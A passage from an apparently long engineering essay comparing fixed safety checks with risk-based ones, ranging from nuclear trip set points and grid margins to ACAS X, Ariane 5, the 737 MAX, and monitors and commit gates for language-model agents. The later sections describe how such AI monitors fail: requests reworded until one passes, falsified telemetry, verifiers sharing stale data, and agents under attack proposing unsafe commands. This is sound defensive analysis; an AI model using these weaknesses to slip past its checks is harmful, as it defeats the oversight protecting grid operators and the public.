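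Few sensors follow a bell curve that far from the centre. Other error distributions have the same standard deviation but heavier tails, so most readings lie closer to the truth and a few lie much further away. The right-hand column below uses a common example, Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation of 0.05 m.

| Margin | Chance of a larger error, bell curve | Chance of a larger error, heavier tails |
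|---|---|---|
| 0.155 m | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 160 |
| 0.24 m | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 530 |
| 0.30 m | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1,050 |

With the heavier tails, the engineer would need a margin of about 3 m to get back to one in a million. But if the laser passes through a glass door and measures the wall behind it, the reading is wrong by metres, and the engineer needs another kind of sensor.

The calculation also fails when errors persist from one reading to the next. Suppose the engineers average 25 quick readings. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 0.01 m, and a margin of 0.048 m gives a failure probability of about one in a million. But part of the error may stay the same across all 25 readings, for instance because someone knocked the scanner out of line. Say this part has a standard deviation of 0.04 m and the part that varies has one of 0.03 m, which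 combine to 0.05 m for a single reading. Averaging shrinks only the varying part, so the average still has a standard deviation of about 0.04 m, and the 0.048 m margin fails about one time in eight.

A persistent error is also more dangerous. After an independent error, the robot moves at most 20 cm before the next verdict, which comes a tenth of a second later and is usually right. A scanner that reads 0.3 m too long all afternoon lets the robot drive into the obstacle. An average of one bad reading in 1,000 could come from a fleet in which every robot occasionally gets a bad reading, or from one in which a single robot in 1,000 gets bad readings all the time.

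### Trip set points in nuclear plants

US rules require nuclear plants to set their automatic trips so that the protective action corrects an abnormal situation before the plant exceeds a safety limit. The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) endorses a 2018 industry standard as an acceptable way to do this.

Engineers work inwards from the safety limit. Their safety analysis assumes that protection starts when a quantity such as pressure reaches a certain value, called the analytical limit. They subtract an allowance for everything that can make the instrument misread to get the limiting trip set point. Technicians then adjust the instrument to a nominal set point, which must be at least as far from the safety limit as the limiting trip set point.

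The pressure vessel can illustrate the subtraction. Suppose that its analytical limit is 10.9 bar and that it has an old transmitter with three independent sources of random error: 0.12 bar from calibration, 0.16 bar from temperature and 0.15 bar from drift, the slow change in an instrument between calibrations. Liquid standing in the connecting pipe also makes it read 0.1 bar too low at all times. Engineers combine the random errors as the square root of the sum of their squares and then add the constant one:

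$$\sqrt{0.12^2 + 0.16^2 + 0.15^2} + 0.1 = 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35 \text{ bar}$$

The limiting trip set point is therefore 10.55 bar. The square root is smaller than the plain sum of 0.43 bar because independent errors rarely all reach their extremes in the same direction at once. That reasoning would fail if hot weather caused both the temperature error and the drift. The standard permits plain addition for errors that are dependent, not random or not bell-shaped. Adding all the terms here would lower the set point to 10.37 bar.

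The 2018 standard requires each of the three random figures to be a 95/95 tolerance bound, meaning that the engineers have 95 per cent confidence that it covers at least 95 per cent of the errors. The confidence requirement is there because engineers see only a sample of the errors, and a smaller sample requires a wider margin. If errors follow a bell curve and the engineers know its standard deviation exactly, a bound of 1.96 standard deviations on either side covers 95 per cent of them. With a sample of 100 instruments the bound has to be about 2.2 standard deviations, and with a sample of ten about 3.4.

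Engineers can set a bound without assuming that errors follow a bell curve. For example, they can test 59 instruments and use the largest error towards danger as the bound. The bound covers less than 95 per cent of such errors only if all 59 fell within the smallest 95 per cent, and the chance of that is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent.

When the data are too scarce for any of this, engineers following the standard choose a bounding value, record their reasons, and treat the value as a 95/95 figure. A total labelled "95/95" may therefore include judgement as well as measurement.

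A two-sided 95 per cent bound leaves 2.5 per cent of errors, or 1 in 40, beyond it on the dangerous side. That is much looser than one in a million, but it is tolerable because the analytical limit lies short of the safety limit and reactors measure important quantities through several channels. Even so, NEI, the US nuclear industry's trade association, disputed a 2014 draft of the NRC's guidance that required the limiting set point to leave at most a 2.5 per cent chance of exceeding the analytical limit.

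Drift is the persistent error that has caused the most trouble in practice. Plants had to report it to the NRC under strict rules, and NRC's *Issue 3* records that the volume of those reports led the agency to consider drift as a generic safety issue. The statistical difficulty is the same as with the robot's averaged readings. A manufacturer may promise that a transmitter drifts by no more than 0.25 per cent of its range in six months, while the plant calibrates it only every 24 months. If the drift always goes the same way, the total over four half-years can reach 1 per cent. If the drift in each half-year is independent of the others, the square-root rule gives 0.5 per cent. The NRC and the industry spent years discussing which rule was appropriate.

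The plants also test the assumption behind the margin. At each periodic test, technicians measure the value at which the trip actually fires. If it lies outside a narrow band around the set point, they must evaluate the channel before returning it to service, even when the shift is in the safe direction, because an unexpected shift suggests a fault. Under the 2018 standard, engineers should estimate drift on the high side when they calculate the margin, so that the margin is not too small, and on the low side when they set the test band, so that the band does not hide a failing instrument.

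### Power lines between countries

European grid operators use a looser allowance and have less experience with it. Each day they calculate how much electricity traders may send across borders the next day in a region stretching from Ireland and France to Romania. The *Day-Ahead Capacity Calculation Methodology of the Core Capacity Calculation Region* (2026), from ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, contains the rules.

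The maximum flow on each important line depends on the current it can physically carry. A 400 kV line that can carry 2,500 A has a maximum of √3 × 400 kV × 2,500 A, or about 1,730 MW. ACER forbids operators to reduce the current limit as a hidden precaution. They must put the whole allowance for errors in forecasting wind, sunshine, demand and trade outside the region into a separate figure, the flow reliability margin. The capacity left for trade is roughly the maximum flow minus this margin and the flow that operators already expect. The market must then keep trades within that capacity, which is a deterministic check.

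Operators are to set the margin by comparing expected with measured flows for every hour of the observation period and taking the 90th percentile of the differences. Forecast errors would then exceed the margin in one hour out of ten. ACER bases the 10 per cent only on experience with earlier schemes of this kind. Such a loose level can work partly because operators calculate most flows as if another line or power station had just failed. An error beyond the margin therefore threatens the line only if trade has used up its capacity and the failure also happens. Even then, operators can change which power stations run.

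Forecast errors are hard to define because operators' own decisions also move the flow away from the forecast, as when they order a power station to reduce output to relieve a line. Counting such departures as errors makes the margin too large, but treating all generation as the operators' decision also removes real errors and makes the margin too small. ACER requires operators to calculate both margins and propose how to choose a value between them.

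They have until 30 September 2028 to complete the first calculation. Until regulators approve the result, every line gets a flat margin of 10 per cent of its maximum flow, which is 173 MW in the example. If the 90th percentile of past errors on that line was 120 MW, the flat margin would withhold 53 MW more from trade than the target requires. If it was 250 MW, the flat margin would be 77 MW too small.

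### A collision-avoidance table computed in advance

Aircraft collision avoidance uses probability much more heavily and still gives a deterministic verdict. Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The system extends both flight paths in straight lines. If they come too close too soon, it models a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds, and picks the direction that gives more separation. Many hand-written rules compensate for sensor noise and for pilots who don't respond as assumed.

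Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, blame the limits of TCAS on this deterministic model of behaviour. In July 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, TCAS instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, and the two aircraft collided. TCAS could have prevented this by detecting that one crew was not complying and reversing its instruction to the other. Its designers later added a rule for that case, but Kochenderfer and colleagues argue that adding rules does not make the whole system robust.

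Their replacement, ACAS X, uses a model that assigns probabilities to what pilots and aircraft may do. The designers assign a large penalty to a near-collision and small penalties to alerts, reversals and demands for a steeper climb. A computer then works backwards from the moment of possible collision. At each earlier step, it calculates the expected penalty for each piece of advice and stores the advice with the lowest.

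Suppose, with invented figures, that a near-collision costs 10,000 and an alert costs 100. If a climb alert cuts the chance of a near-collision from 3 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the expected cost is 300 for silence and 100 + 50 = 150 for the alert, so the table holds "climb". If the alert cuts the chance from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, the expected cost is 100 for silence and 100 + 20 = 120 for the alert, so the system stays silent. The designers don't set an alert threshold directly, because it follows from the costs and the probabilities.

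The real model can need up to 10 million states, but the calculation takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produces a table of about 300 MB. Manufacturers receive the same certified table, and an update replaces the table without changing the program.

ACAS X also uses probability during flight. Every second, it turns its sensor measurements into a set of possible positions and speeds, each with a weight, and looks up the advice with the lowest expected cost across them. It therefore resembles design B, the robot check with a risk score and a fixed threshold. Its advice is deterministic as long as the software calculates the weights by a fixed procedure.

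The new system, ACAS X, clearly outperformed TCAS in its developers' simulations. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) compares the two by risk ratio, the chance of a near-collision with the system divided by the chance without it. A near-collision is two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. In millions of simulated encounters based on US radar data, the ratio was 3.60 per cent for TCAS and 1.48 per cent for ACAS X, a reduction of 59 per cent. These totals include near-collisions that the systems themselves caused, which ACAS X halved. ACAS X also issued 28 per cent fewer alerts of the most disruptive kind. The paper gives the reduction in all alerts as 59 per cent in its summary but 50 per cent in its results.

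Part of the improvement may be specific to the tests used, because Holland and colleagues adjusted the costs nine times in fifteen months and judged each version on much the same tests. The alert figures come from replays of encounters recorded by a TCAS monitoring programme, and these may under-represent situations in which only ACAS X would have sounded an alert.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues report 1.5 million simulated encounters in which both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system. The risk ratio was 0.8 per cent for TCAS and 0.28 per cent for ACAS X, while the alert rate fell less, from 0.51 to 0.42. They note that the risk cannot reach zero, because sensors are noisy, pilots take time to respond and a system that alerts too often is unacceptable. To find the remaining near-collisions, they let a search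 program choose the simulator's random seeds. Because each seed fixes what happens next, the program could return to any promising moment and continue differently from there. It found likely near-collisions far more efficiently than random sampling.

*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) took a formal approach to the table, working out the positions and speeds at which a given piece of advice is safe under stated assumptions, such as how quickly the pilot reacts. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates the theorem: if the aircraft starts in the safe region for its current advice, and the system issues new advice only inside the safe region for that advice, no collision can happen, however long the encounter lasts. This is the same invariant argument used for the pressure vessel.

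*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* compares the theorem with a version of the real system and reports cases in which the system's advice conflicts with the theorem. A conflict does not prove that a collision would follow, because the theorem's basic region covers advice that stays safe without any further advice, whereas ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice a second later. But each conflict shows the developers exactly which entries to examine, which an average over millions of encounters cannot do.

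According to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), earlier analyses left a gap in the proofs by severely restricting how the other aircraft could manoeuvre. Other researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the table with less memory, but the methods for verifying such networks work poorly on the curved boundaries of the safe regions.

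### Thresholds calibrated to a target error rate

Engineers who have a risk score but no reliable model of its errors can set the threshold from examples. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) does this for a monitor that checks a language model's answer while the model is generating it. A separate model scores each step for safety, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold, which is the same for every step and every conversation.

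To choose it, they collect past answers that people or another model have labelled safe or unsafe. Suppose that the aim is to raise false alarms on at most 5 per cent of safe answers. If *k* of *n* safe examples would trigger an alarm at a given threshold, the method accepts that threshold only if

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le 0.05$$

With 99 safe examples, the highest acceptable threshold is the one that flags four of them, since (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) is exactly 5 per cent. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the next, unseen answer. The same formula works for missed hazards if engineers count unsafe examples instead.

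The formula also implies that engineers need at least 999 unsafe examples to limit missed hazards to 1 in 1,000, and the monitor must catch them all. A limit of 1 in a million requires at least 999,999. A chemical plant will never have that many real emergencies, so it would have to rely on simulated ones, and the guarantee would depend on the simulator.

Schirmer and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems and harmful conversations. Its false-alarm rate stayed at or below the target, and it caught errors earlier than a more elaborate statistical monitor, typically about halfway through an answer. At a false-alarm rate of about 30 per cent, it caught more than 90 per cent of wrong solutions when it used scores from a model trained to judge mathematical steps. It caught only about half when it used the writing model's own confidence in its words, which is available without extra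 computation.

The guarantee averages over both the examples that the engineers might have collected and future cases. An unlucky collection can therefore give a threshold that fails to meet the target. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that meets the target for all but a chosen small fraction of possible collections, but its threshold is more cautious. Averaging over future cases can also hide differences between hazards. A 5 per cent rate of missed hazards could mean 1 per cent for nine-tenths of hazards and 41 per cent for the remaining tenth, and that tenth could be the hazards that kill people.

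Both versions require future cases to come from the same mixture as the examples. A new catalyst, a different season or a proposer that rewords its requests until one passes breaks this condition, and the threshold alone does not show when this has happened.

*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several scores in order of priority. For example, the system refuses if an answer has a high danger score, but only puts a warning before the answer if it has a high uncertainty score. The method keeps each kind of risk close to its own limit, again on average over many users.

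### The case for acting on risk directly

Critics of fixed thresholds object that a yes-or-no verdict discards information. The robot's check returns "allow" at both 1.61 m and 20 m, although a sensible driver would be slowing down at 1.61 m. The loss matters most when risks accumulate. If each of ten successive actions carries a 0.9 per cent risk, a check with a 1 per cent threshold allows all ten, and the combined risk is about 8.6 per cent. A system that keeps the risk figures can add them up and stop after the fifth action.

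Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *ProbGuard* that the opening words of a language model's answer should not be labelled safe or unsafe, because the same opening can lead to either kind of ending. To estimate the risk of an opening, they had the model finish it 16 times and measured the fraction of endings that were unsafe. They then trained a second model to predict that fraction from the probabilities the first model assigned to its possible next words. The predictions had a squared error about 80 per cent lower than that of the best competing method. When they used the predictions to cut answers short after the first ten steps, at most 1 per cent of attacks succeeded for each of six attack methods.

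This is strong evidence for a better score, but somebody still has to choose the risk threshold for cutting an answer short. The random sampling took place during training, just as the heavy computing for ACAS X took place before flight. Sixteen continuations also give only a coarse measure of small risks, because if an opening's true risk is 1 per cent, all sixteen will end safely 85 per cent of the time.

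A second objection is that uniform limits may protect against the wrong things. The flat 10 per cent margin on European power lines gives too much protection to a line with predictable flows and too little to a line near large wind farms, for the same total restriction on trade. The objection is stronger when engineers are choosing which hazards to guard against at all.

Nuclear engineers have two ways of making that choice. In deterministic safety analysis, they list a set of severe accidents, assume unfavourable conditions and show that the plant stays within its limits in each one. In probabilistic analysis, they estimate how often each accident would happen and how bad it would be. The total risk is the sum

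$$R = \sum_i f_i\,c_i$$

where *f_i* is the yearly frequency of accident *i* and *c_i* is its consequence.

For decades, reactor design focused on the sudden break of the largest cooling pipe, but small leaks can pose a greater risk because they happen more often. Suppose a large break happens once every 10,000 years and the emergency cooling then fails in 1 case in 100, so large breaks melt the core once every million years. If a small leak happens once every 300 years and the cooling fails in 1 case in 1,000, small leaks melt the core once every 300,000 years. That is more than three times as often, even though the plant handles each small leak better. The Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975, similarly found that small leaks contributed more to the risk from real reactors than large breaks did. Four years later, at Three Mile Island, a loss of feedwater in the non-nuclear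 part of the plant caused a relief valve on the reactor's cooling system to open. The valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape, creating a small leak.

### When the estimates are too weak

The calculation for the two leaks also shows that probabilistic analysis depends on estimates of how often events happen. If small leaks happened once in 3,000 years instead of 300, the large break would be the bigger risk. Engineers have enough data on small leaks to settle that question. For an event that nobody has seen, two reasonable analysts' estimates may differ by a factor of a hundred or more. For example, the bell curve and the heavier-tailed curve for the robot's scanner have the same standard deviation, and a few dozen test readings may not be enough to tell them apart. Yet the chance of a 0.24 m error is one in a million under the bell curve and 1 in 530 under the heavier-tailed one.

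A margin has the same problem, since it comes from the same uncertain curve. But engineers use the curve only once, at the design stage, where colleagues can challenge it and somebody can choose 0.4 m to be careful. A check that calculates a fresh risk for every situation uses the curve every time, and its errors may be largest in the unusual situations where it matters most. ACAS X does better than most because its designers had nine months of national radar data, and because encounters between two aircraft resemble one another far more than faults in a chemical plant do.

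Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, argue that engineers should largely do without probabilities where hazards are new. The formula for *R* works only if someone can list the possible accidents and estimate how often each will happen. Nobody can do this for systems built on language models, especially when an attacker adapts to the defences. They recommend a catalogue of more than 100 strategies from other fields, such as safety factors, layers of different defences, fail-safe states and firebreaks that contain damage. For example, a lift designer who makes the cable several times stronger than necessary doesn't need to know how often 15 people will crowd into the lift.

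The evidence for the strategies is mostly that they are familiar and sometimes overlooked. When a team reviewed the catalogue for a project to reduce a language model's false answers, it judged 15 per cent of the strategies highly promising and new to the project. That is little evidence of how much risk the strategies remove. Without probabilities, it is hard to tell whether a fivefold safety factor is prudent or wasteful.

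Gutfraind and Bier accept much of this. They note that overlapping defences add cost and complexity and can create new ways to fail, as at Three Mile Island. They also expect risk management to rely more on estimated frequencies as data accumulate, because these may help identify cheaper protection. European grid operators are making a similar change. They now use a flat 10 per cent margin and will switch to a statistical one once they have measured their own errors for at least a year.

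## When a fixed check is wrong every time

A deterministic check repeats its wrong verdicts as reliably as its correct ones. Its verdict depends on its set points, the engineers' model of how the plant behaves, and the readings and records that describe the plant's current state. An error in any of these can make the check allow something dangerous even when its software works exactly as specified.

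Electricity grids show the problem clearly because their checks rely heavily on models. Before an operator disconnects a power line, a check has to calculate how the remaining lines will share the load. Unlike the pressure trip, which compares one reading with one number, this calculation needs an accurate model of the whole network.

### Zero unsafe releases in 500 trials

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a check for language-model agents that control a power grid. An agent can submit only a few types of command, such as opening a line, changing a generator's output or cutting part of a district's supply. The check calculates the resulting power flows and releases the command if the network stays connected, every line and generator stays within its limits, and the lost supply does not exceed a set amount. Otherwise the grid stays as it is, and a human operator receives a list of the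 limits the command would have broken.

Rafy tested the simulation-based check on a simulated network with 14 connection points and 20 lines. A simple program replaced the language model and proposed unsafe actions at a preset rate. In 500 trials that represented an agent under attack, it made 421 unsafe proposals. A check of the commands' format let all of them through, and a filter for suspicious phrases let through 210. The simulation-based check let none through and did not block any safe action.

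The zero follows almost automatically from the set-up. Rafy judged which proposals were unsafe using the same flow calculation, line ratings and limits as the check, so a proposal counted as unsafe exactly when the check's rule would block it. If the model had listed a line's rating at ten times its true value, the check and the scoring would both have treated dangerous overloads as safe, and the result would still have been zero.

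Rafy therefore presents the result as evidence of conformance, not of safety. The software applies its rule correctly and no command got around it. This is useful to know because a programming error could easily have produced some misses. But the experiment could not have revealed an error in the model, even with a thousand times as many trials.

Rafy then tested the check on a grid that differed from the check's model. In one series, the true load at each point differed randomly from the measured load by up to a given percentage. In the other, every line could carry less than the model assumed. The table shows the share of unsafe actions that the check allowed.

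| Size of the error | Random errors in measured loads | All line ratings lower than modelled |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Load errors do less damage because some are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel in the flow on any one line. The rating errors are all in the dangerous direction, so they don't cancel, like the part of the scanner's error that remained after averaging 25 readings.

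If the model rates a line at 100 MW but the line can carry only 80 MW, the check will allow every action that would put 90 MW on it until somebody corrects the rating. A check that limited flows to 80 per cent of each modelled rating would catch these overloads. But if the 100 MW rating were correct, that check would block every safe action that puts between 80 and 100 MW on the line.

The percentages are weak evidence about any real grid, because Rafy invented the line ratings so that the limits would matter, and the calculation leaves out voltage and the way one failure can cause others.

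### Wrong records on a neighbourhood grid

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) uses two separate simulations of a feeder, the part of a grid that distributes power to a neighbourhood, with 26 solar installations. One represents the real feeder, and the other, built from the operator's records and measurements, is the model inside the check. Exporting more power raises the voltage, so when groups of installations request to export more, the check must determine whether the voltage will stay no more than 5 per cent above its nominal value.

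The standard check in the study estimates the present voltages, tests the measurements for inconsistencies, simulates the request and approves it if the highest predicted voltage is within the limit. It worked well with correct records, approving 3 per cent of the unsafe requests and rejecting 3 per cent of the safe ones. The cases were hard because Xia chose the requests so that every safe one would end within 1 per cent of the limit.

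Ordinary clerical errors were enough to make the standard check approve 42 per cent of the unsafe requests. A feeder carries power on three sets of wires, called phases, and a small solar installation usually connects to just one. If the records list the wrong phase, the simulation adds the new power to a phase that can take it, while the actual voltage rises on another.

Xia's alternative keeps the standard check and adds two tests. The first uses up to four readings from customers' smart meters, which reach the operator by a separate route. Suppose the operator estimates that the voltage is 3.5 per cent above nominal, and the simulation predicts a rise of 1 point. The standard check approves the request because the total, 4.5 per cent, is below the 5 per cent limit. If a meter near the solar installations reads 4.4 per cent above nominal, the new test adds the same predicted rise to that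 reading, gets 5.4 per cent and blocks the request.

In the second test, the operator applies a quarter or half of the request as a trial step and compares the change in voltage with the predicted change. A meter that always reads slightly high does not affect the comparison, because its error is the same before and after the step. The trial tests the model, which meter readings alone cannot do.

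| Error in the records | Standard check | Standard check with a 0.5% margin | Meter readings and trial step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar installation listed on the wrong phase | 42% | 13% | 12% |
| Line impedance 60% higher than recorded | 24% | 0% | 10% |
| Automatic voltage control recorded as on, but off | 12% | 0% | 3% |
| Voltage regulator recorded one step too low | 14% | 0% | 1% |
| *Safe requests rejected when records are correct* | 3% | 51% | 22% |

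The first four rows give the share of unsafe requests that each check approved. On these rows, the simple margin did as well as or better than the meters and the trial step. But it rejected about half of the safe requests (last row), mostly because of the cases Xia chose. The safe requests would have ended at voltages spread evenly between 4 and 4.95 per cent above nominal, and a 0.5 per cent margin lowers the cut-off to 4.5 per cent, so nearly half of them lie above it. On a feeder where most requests end far below the limit, the margin would reject a much smaller share of safe requests.

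When the records contained a larger error, such as the wrong position for a switch, the measurements could disagree so badly with the model that the standard check rejected every request, safe or unsafe. It would keep doing so until somebody corrected the records.

With the meters and the trial step, the check still missed 12 per cent of unsafe requests when phase labels were wrong. Some misses occurred because the meters' own phase labels come from the same faulty records. In most of the others, the check had used the smaller trial step, whose effect was hard to distinguish from measurement noise. A larger step would be easier to detect but riskier, because the step is itself an action on the real grid. In about 1 in 1,000 simulated cases with wrong phase labels, the step alone pushed the voltage over the limit.

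Independent readings have other drawbacks. A meter reading on request takes minutes. The meters are also imperfect, so the check rejected many safe requests close to the limit. Adding meters to increase the readings per request from one to sixteen raised the share of safe requests rejected from 11 to 37 per cent, because each extra reading is another chance for an error to put a safe request on the wrong side of the limit.

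Xia also tested deliberate deception: falsified telemetry defeated the standard check, while language-model agents that consulted independent meters mostly avoided violations.

### Second opinions from the same data

Engineers who distrust one check often add another, but the two can fail together if they use the same faulty data. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, measured the effect for agents that change software systems, for example by restarting jobs or altering access permissions. Two language-model verifiers had to approve each proposed change. They could be the same model asked twice or two different models, and they could read the same copy of the data or copies from separate sources. Faults in the test made some copies out of date, so a withdrawn approval might still appear in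 the data.

When the same model answered twice from the same source, the pair approved 74.2 per cent of unsafe changes. Replacing one of them with a different model reduced this to 62.9 per cent. Keeping one model but giving it a second, independent source reduced it to 33.3 per cent, and changing both reduced it to 22.9 per cent. Zheng and colleagues repeated the test with simple rule-based verifiers whose own errors were independent by design. Two different verifiers approved 65.9 per cent with shared data and 22.8 per cent with an independent source, almost the same as two different language models. So the shared data caused most of the joint failures, and the verifiers' habits as language models mattered less.

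The benefit disappeared when every source was out of date. Two different models with separate sources still approved 41.4 per cent of the unsafe changes. In a separate test on questions about financial tables, the small models judged so poorly that a correct second table did not help them. One rejected every answer, and the other approved slightly more wrong answers with the correct table than with the corrupted one.

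Data can be correct when checked but out of date by the time of the action. In 36 trials with a real database, another program changed the data between the last check and the agent's action, and every method that relied only on earlier readings let through the same 12 unsafe changes. A rule that rechecked all the conditions inside the database operation let through none in 216 trials, including these 36. A plant cannot recheck and act in a single step like this because a valve takes time to move, so the safety margin has to cover whatever can change in the meantime.

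Combining different methods can help, as can using diverse data. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) compared combinations of checks on 1,119 labelled agent actions and expressed each result as an equivalent number of independent layers. Two language-model judges equalled only about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while a fixed rule combined with one judge equalled 1.86 to 2.09. If each layer missed 10 per cent of unsafe actions, two judges would together miss about 4 to 6 per cent, and a rule with a judge about 1 per cent.

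Yang did not test an opponent who adapts to the checks and might find actions that pass both. The result also covers only errors in judging the same recorded actions. If the record is false, a fixed rule and a language model can both judge it correctly and still approve an unsafe action.

### Two identical computers on Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the two computers that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. They had identical hardware and software, and one ran alongside the other as a spare. The spare stopped first, and the active computer stopped for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later.

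In each unit, the software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a format that cannot hold values above 32,767, and the number was too large. The software came from the earlier Ariane 4 rocket. Its engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this error but protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

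For this variable on Ariane 4, the reasoning held in practice, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The calculation that failed served only to align the unit before lift-off, so it was no longer needed by then. Engineers had let it keep running into the flight so that Ariane 4 could restart quickly after a late hold in the countdown.

The spare was there in case of a random hardware failure. It gave no protection against the design fault, because the two units ran the same software on nearly the same measurements.

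The specification required a unit to shut down after any software error of this kind, which made the error fatal. Shutting down is sensible when a chip has broken and a healthy spare is available. The Board found that the Ariane programme habitually prepared only for random hardware failures, and that the software had switched off two healthy units. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had never happened, and the rocket broke apart.

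Different software in the backup unit might have saved the flight, but only if its designers had made a different assumption about horizontal velocity. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification for these units. Two teams working from that specification could both have designed for Ariane 4's speeds, and the project would have paid to write, test and maintain two programs with the same flaw. The simple, possibly perfect channel at the Sizewell B reactor has a stronger claim to independence because it uses different technology and its perfection is judged against what safety requires.

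### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors for angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) used only one of them. MCAS was part of the flight controls rather than a safety check, but it followed the same kind of fixed rule. When the angle exceeded a threshold in manual flight with the flaps up, it moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. This was meant to make the control column feel heavier, as regulations require.

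If the sensor gave a falsely high angle of attack, MCAS pushed the nose down in level flight. According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), each push could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. When pilots countered it with the electric trim switches and then let go, MCAS reset and pushed again five seconds later. This could repeat for as long as the false reading lasted.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 after false data from a replacement sensor activated MCAS. The sensor had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair, and nobody had noticed. In March 2019, false data from a single sensor activated MCAS again, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

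The designers had in effect relied on the pilots as a second channel. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and the crew switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. But the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, reported in its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) that the crews in the accidents faced several alarms at once, had not received adequate training on MCAS and did not react as Boeing had assumed. It concluded that Boeing had failed to identify the risk of relying on a single source of data because of weaknesses in its processes.

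Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, treats that as evidence against the regulations, since a compliant aircraft had crashed twice in less than five months. In its account, the crashes resulted from a combination of faulty assumptions by the engineers, poor management and weak oversight, so the single sensor explains only part of them.

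### When the right verdict is "unknown"

The revised MCAS compares both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software cannot determine which one is right, so it lights a warning and switches off MCAS and a related function, Speed Trim, for the rest of the flight. In practice this is a third verdict, "unknown". Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to be wide enough for normal differences between sensors on opposite sides of the fuselage, but narrow enough to stop a false reading from activating MCAS.

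The aircraft loses both functions whenever a sensor fails in this way. That loss is acceptable on the 737 MAX because EASA's flight tests confirmed that the aircraft remains stable without MCAS. Comparing two sensors would also miss an error that shifted both by the same amount. According to the FAA's summary, the damage from a wrong activation is further limited because MCAS may now push the nose down only once for each episode of high angle of attack, and never so far that pilots cannot hold the aircraft level with the control column alone. EASA and Boeing also agreed on a later improvement to the angle-of-attack system.

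Ariane 5 had no such harmless fallback, because a rocket in flight cannot carry on without guidance. The Inquiry Board therefore recommended that no sensor should stop sending its best available data. That can also be dangerous if a computer treats a poor estimate as a good one. Designers therefore have to plan a response to an "unknown" verdict, based on what the machine can do safely without the check's answer.

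A common response is to ask a person. Zheng and colleagues tried a strict combination that checked the conditions it could test directly, then consulted an independent source, and passed the case to a person if the first check was unavailable. Without any check, 55.7 per cent of cases were completed safely and 44.2 per cent ended in an unsafe action. The strict combination cut unsafe actions to 0.8 per cent, but it completed only 31.4 per cent of cases safely by itself and passed 56.2 per cent to a person. The study assumed that the person always handles a case safely, but a control-room operator who has to decide more than half of all cases under time pressure will make some mistakes.

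### Stating where a check is valid

The Inquiry Board found that the specification of Ariane's measuring units stated no limits on their use. A statement that the software worked only up to a certain horizontal velocity would have shown at once that it did not fit Ariane 5. The Board thought such a declaration should be mandatory for every mission-critical device.

A declared limit is most useful if the check can also test it while the plant runs. The proof for the pressure vessel assumes that the pressure never rises faster than 0.5 bar per second. Engineers could add a second rule that closes the valve if readings taken one second apart differ by more than 0.5 bar. Suppose a new catalyst makes the pressure climb from 8 bar at 1 bar per second. The ordinary trip at 10 bar would act too late, and the pressure could reach about 12.4 bar given the delays in the components' contracts. The new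 rule would act sooner and keep the peak to about 11 bar.

The new rule would also cause false trips. Each reading can be wrong by 0.1 bar, so the difference between two readings can be wrong by 0.2 bar. A harmless rise of just over 0.3 bar per second could therefore shut the plant down. Comparing readings four seconds apart, with a limit of 2 bar, would reduce the error in the measured rate to 0.05 bar per second. But the fast rise from 8 bar would then take about two seconds to exceed the limit, by which time the ordinary trip would be acting.

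Some assumptions are hard to check by measurement. A grid operator cannot easily see from the control room that a line's true rating is 20 per cent below the recorded one, and has to rely on inspections and cautious ratings. Every change of equipment or use also requires rechecking the assumptions, which takes time and money.

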